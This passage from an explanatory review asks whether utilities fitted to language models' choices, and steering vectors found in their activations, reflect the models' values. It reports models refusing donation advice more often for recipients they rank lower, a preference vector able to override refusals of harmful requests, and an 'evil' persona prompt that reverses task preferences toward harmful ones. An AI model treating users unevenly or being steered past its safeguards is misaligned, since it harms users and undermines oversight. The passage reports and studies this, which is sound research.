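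Their choice model assigns a cost to a false alarm ($c_{FP}$), a missed illness ($c_{FN}$) and a deferral ($c_D$). The expected costs of the three decisions are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

and the softmax rule makes cheaper decisions more likely. Suppose a missed illness costs 4, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5. At a probability of 30%, the expected costs are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so deferring is best. At 5% they are 0.95, 0.2 and 0.5, and the model should rule the illness out.

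The researchers fitted these costs to the decisions and also asked each model to state its own. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, implied the decision the model made. For the last column, the decision prompt included the probability the model had given earlier.

| Model | Stated costs | Stated costs, for the specific case | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
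|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

Asking a model for its priorities is a poor substitute for fitting them, at least for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. For Llama, the fitted costs matched its decisions barely better than the costs it stated for the specific case. The comparison also favors the fitted costs, because the researchers seem to have scored them on the same decisions they were fitted to. In some settings the models almost always deferred, so always deferring would also have matched those decisions well.

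A harder test is whether the fitted costs predict how a model's decisions improve when it is told which costs to use. When Yamin and colleagues ran this test, the improvement predicted from the original fit correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56, which is useful but leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs refitted to the new decisions. Because that fit already used the new decisions, the higher correlation shows that the formula can describe the new behavior, not that it predicted it.

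The fitted costs did not predict how much the models' decisions would improve when the prompt included the correct probabilities. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26, whereas costs that were a stable trait should have made the improvement predictable. Refitting showed that the prediction failed because the models acted as if deferral had a higher cost once the prompt contained a number. Changing the information also changed the apparent preferences, so costs fitted without probabilities in the prompt don't apply even to the same patients with probabilities added.

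Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, examined a wider range of behavior. They had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 potential donation recipients in pairs, ranked the recipients for each model, and then looked for effects of that ranking in separate conversations. The models used as little reasoning as the providers' settings allowed.

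| Conduct | Correlation with the model's own ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice, more often for less preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, slightly negative in one, none in two |
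| Completing longer tasks with tools | No evidence of an effect |

The correlations weaken as the task becomes less like the original question, "Which do you prefer?" "Which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question. The donation prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the model to give its own view. The refusals are more striking because nobody asked the models to treat the recipients differently. For reading questions, the effects on accuracy were small even in the two models with clear positive correlations.

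These results agree with those of Zhou and Ackerman, whose models wrote no better for rewards they had ranked highly. Features of the texts, such as length and vocabulary, also showed no reliable difference between high-ranked and low-ranked rewards. Elicited generosity likewise mostly disappeared in the games of Abels and colleagues. A weight fitted to isolated choices therefore seems a reasonable guide to the advice a model will give on similar questions, but a poor guide to how hard it will work or how it will bargain.

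### Changing activations to change choices

A quantity can predict a model's answers well without causing them. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that could predict a model's utilities from its activations, but the model may not use those utilities when it chooses. To test whether it does, a researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the choices change.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics, coding, fiction and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector.

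The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and remained accurate for topics left out of training. It also did better than a probe trained on a text encoder, a separate model that represents a text's meaning but isn't involved in the choice. That makes it less likely that the probe merely recognizes topics.

To test causation, the researchers added the vector to Gemma's activations while it processed one task and subtracted it while it processed the other. At a strength of only 6% of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers saw the results before choosing which range of strengths to display, but that selection is unlikely to explain such a large swing. They report this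 control only for Gemma, so the result shows a causal effect on task choice in one model.

Preferences could be read most accurately at layer 32, but choices were easiest to change at layer 23. This is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that what it reads causes the model's choices.

Cook and colleagues also shifted choices in allocation games toward higher payoffs by adding control vectors, which are learned directions, to a model's activations. This shows that the choices can be changed, but not that the model contains a quantity corresponding to the fitted dislike of inequality.

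Neither experiment establishes the mechanism claim for an honesty weight. The preference vector tracks how favorable a task is overall, whereas a weight measures how much one feature contributes to that. The closest result is that the vector gave clearly higher scores to true statements than to false ones in both models, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. This doesn't show how much kindness would offset a lie.

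A direct test would change the model's internal representation of one feature at a time. If the fitted coefficients are 1.5 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness, increasing an answer's represented honesty by half a unit should add 0.75 to its log odds of being chosen, which would raise a 73% choice rate to 85%. The same increase in kindness should raise the rate only to 78%. If the two changes had equal effects, the fitted weights would still summarize the model's answers but wouldn't describe how the model produces them.

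### What it takes to hold a value

Whether a fitted weight represents one of a model's values depends partly on what counts as a value. On the most permissive view, an agent has a preference if attributing one to it explains its behavior well. Economists who study revealed preference work this way, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a general version that he called the intentional stance. For example, someone can play better against a chess program by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, without knowing anything about its code. We judge people this way too, as when we conclude from a friend's behavior that she values honesty, without examining her brain.

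The problem is that many preferences can explain the same behavior, as brevity and kindness did on the first two menus. A defender can reply that a preference has to explain behavior in every situation, including the third menu. This answers the brevity example but not Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which already covers every situation. The reply also makes the view more demanding, because a preference that explains forced choices but has no effect on essays or games explains only a small part of what the model does.

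Others think a value must be a representation inside the agent that guides its behavior. Two assistants might give the same answers to every question tested so far, one because it weighs honesty and the other because it memorized suitable replies. We would expect only the first to stay honest in a new kind of case, and the difference between them is internal. The experiment by Gilg and colleagues is good evidence that at least one model contains something that plays part of this role.

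However, the requirement may be too strict, since we attribute values to people without having located them in the brain. It may also be too easy to meet. Gilg and colleagues found that their vector could override refusals of harmful requests. We would expect this from a preference, but also from a general signal to go ahead with a task, which few people would call a value.

Another doubt is whose values the fitted weights describe. A language model can play many characters, and on the persona view, the usual helpful assistant is just the default one. A fit to the model's answers would then describe the character, as a study of Hamlet's choices describes Hamlet and not the actor. When Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to be evil, its preferences among tasks correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. On the preference vector, harmful requests scored well below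 harmless ones by default but above them under the evil prompt. With the text encoder, they still scored lower under the evil prompt.

The characters aren't entirely separate, though. The probe trained on the default assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, better than the −0.15 expected if it had learned only the assistant's preferences. Steering with the same vector shifted choices under all six persona prompts tested, from about 5% to 95% on average. But Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters. A study by Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Slama and colleagues, found value orientations stable under diverse persona prompts, so the evidence on how far a prompt can change a model's values is mixed.

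The persona view matters less in practice, because companies train their models to act as the assistant and most users deal with the assistant. Its fitted weights are therefore the ones users need to know. It is safest to attribute a weight to a particular model under a particular prompt. Researchers who want to say more about the model itself should repeat the fit under several personas.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that utilities capture values at all. They write mainly about human values and how AI systems should serve them, but their arguments also apply to utilities fitted to a language model's choices. They hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a utility records the resulting preferences but not the reasons behind them. For example, calling an answer cruel both describes it and gives a reason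 against it, and a kindness score of 0.1 loses most of that. They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone who refuses to lie to a friend and also refuses to hurt her may have no rate for trading honesty against kindness.

GPT-4 Turbo's refusal to tell even helpful lies in the mushroom task was similar. Still, a utility can predict choices without reproducing the reasoning behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call rational choice theory "wildly successful" as a theoretical assumption, and accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Modeling one well-defined conflict, such as whether to be frank or kind about a friend's baking, may be such a task, but a single honesty weight for everything an assistant does is much harder to defend.

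Researchers can also test for incommensurable values instead of assuming there are none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing utilities as intervals instead of single numbers, which leaves two options unranked when their intervals overlap. A simpler step is to let the model decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas with two extra options, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases the model can't decide. They excluded these answers when ranking the values and separately reported how often models gave them. That frequency can matter more than the ranking. If a model answered "Depends" in 90 of 100 dilemmas and favored honesty in eight of the other ten, the ranking would show an 80% preference for honesty even though the model had mostly declined to choose.
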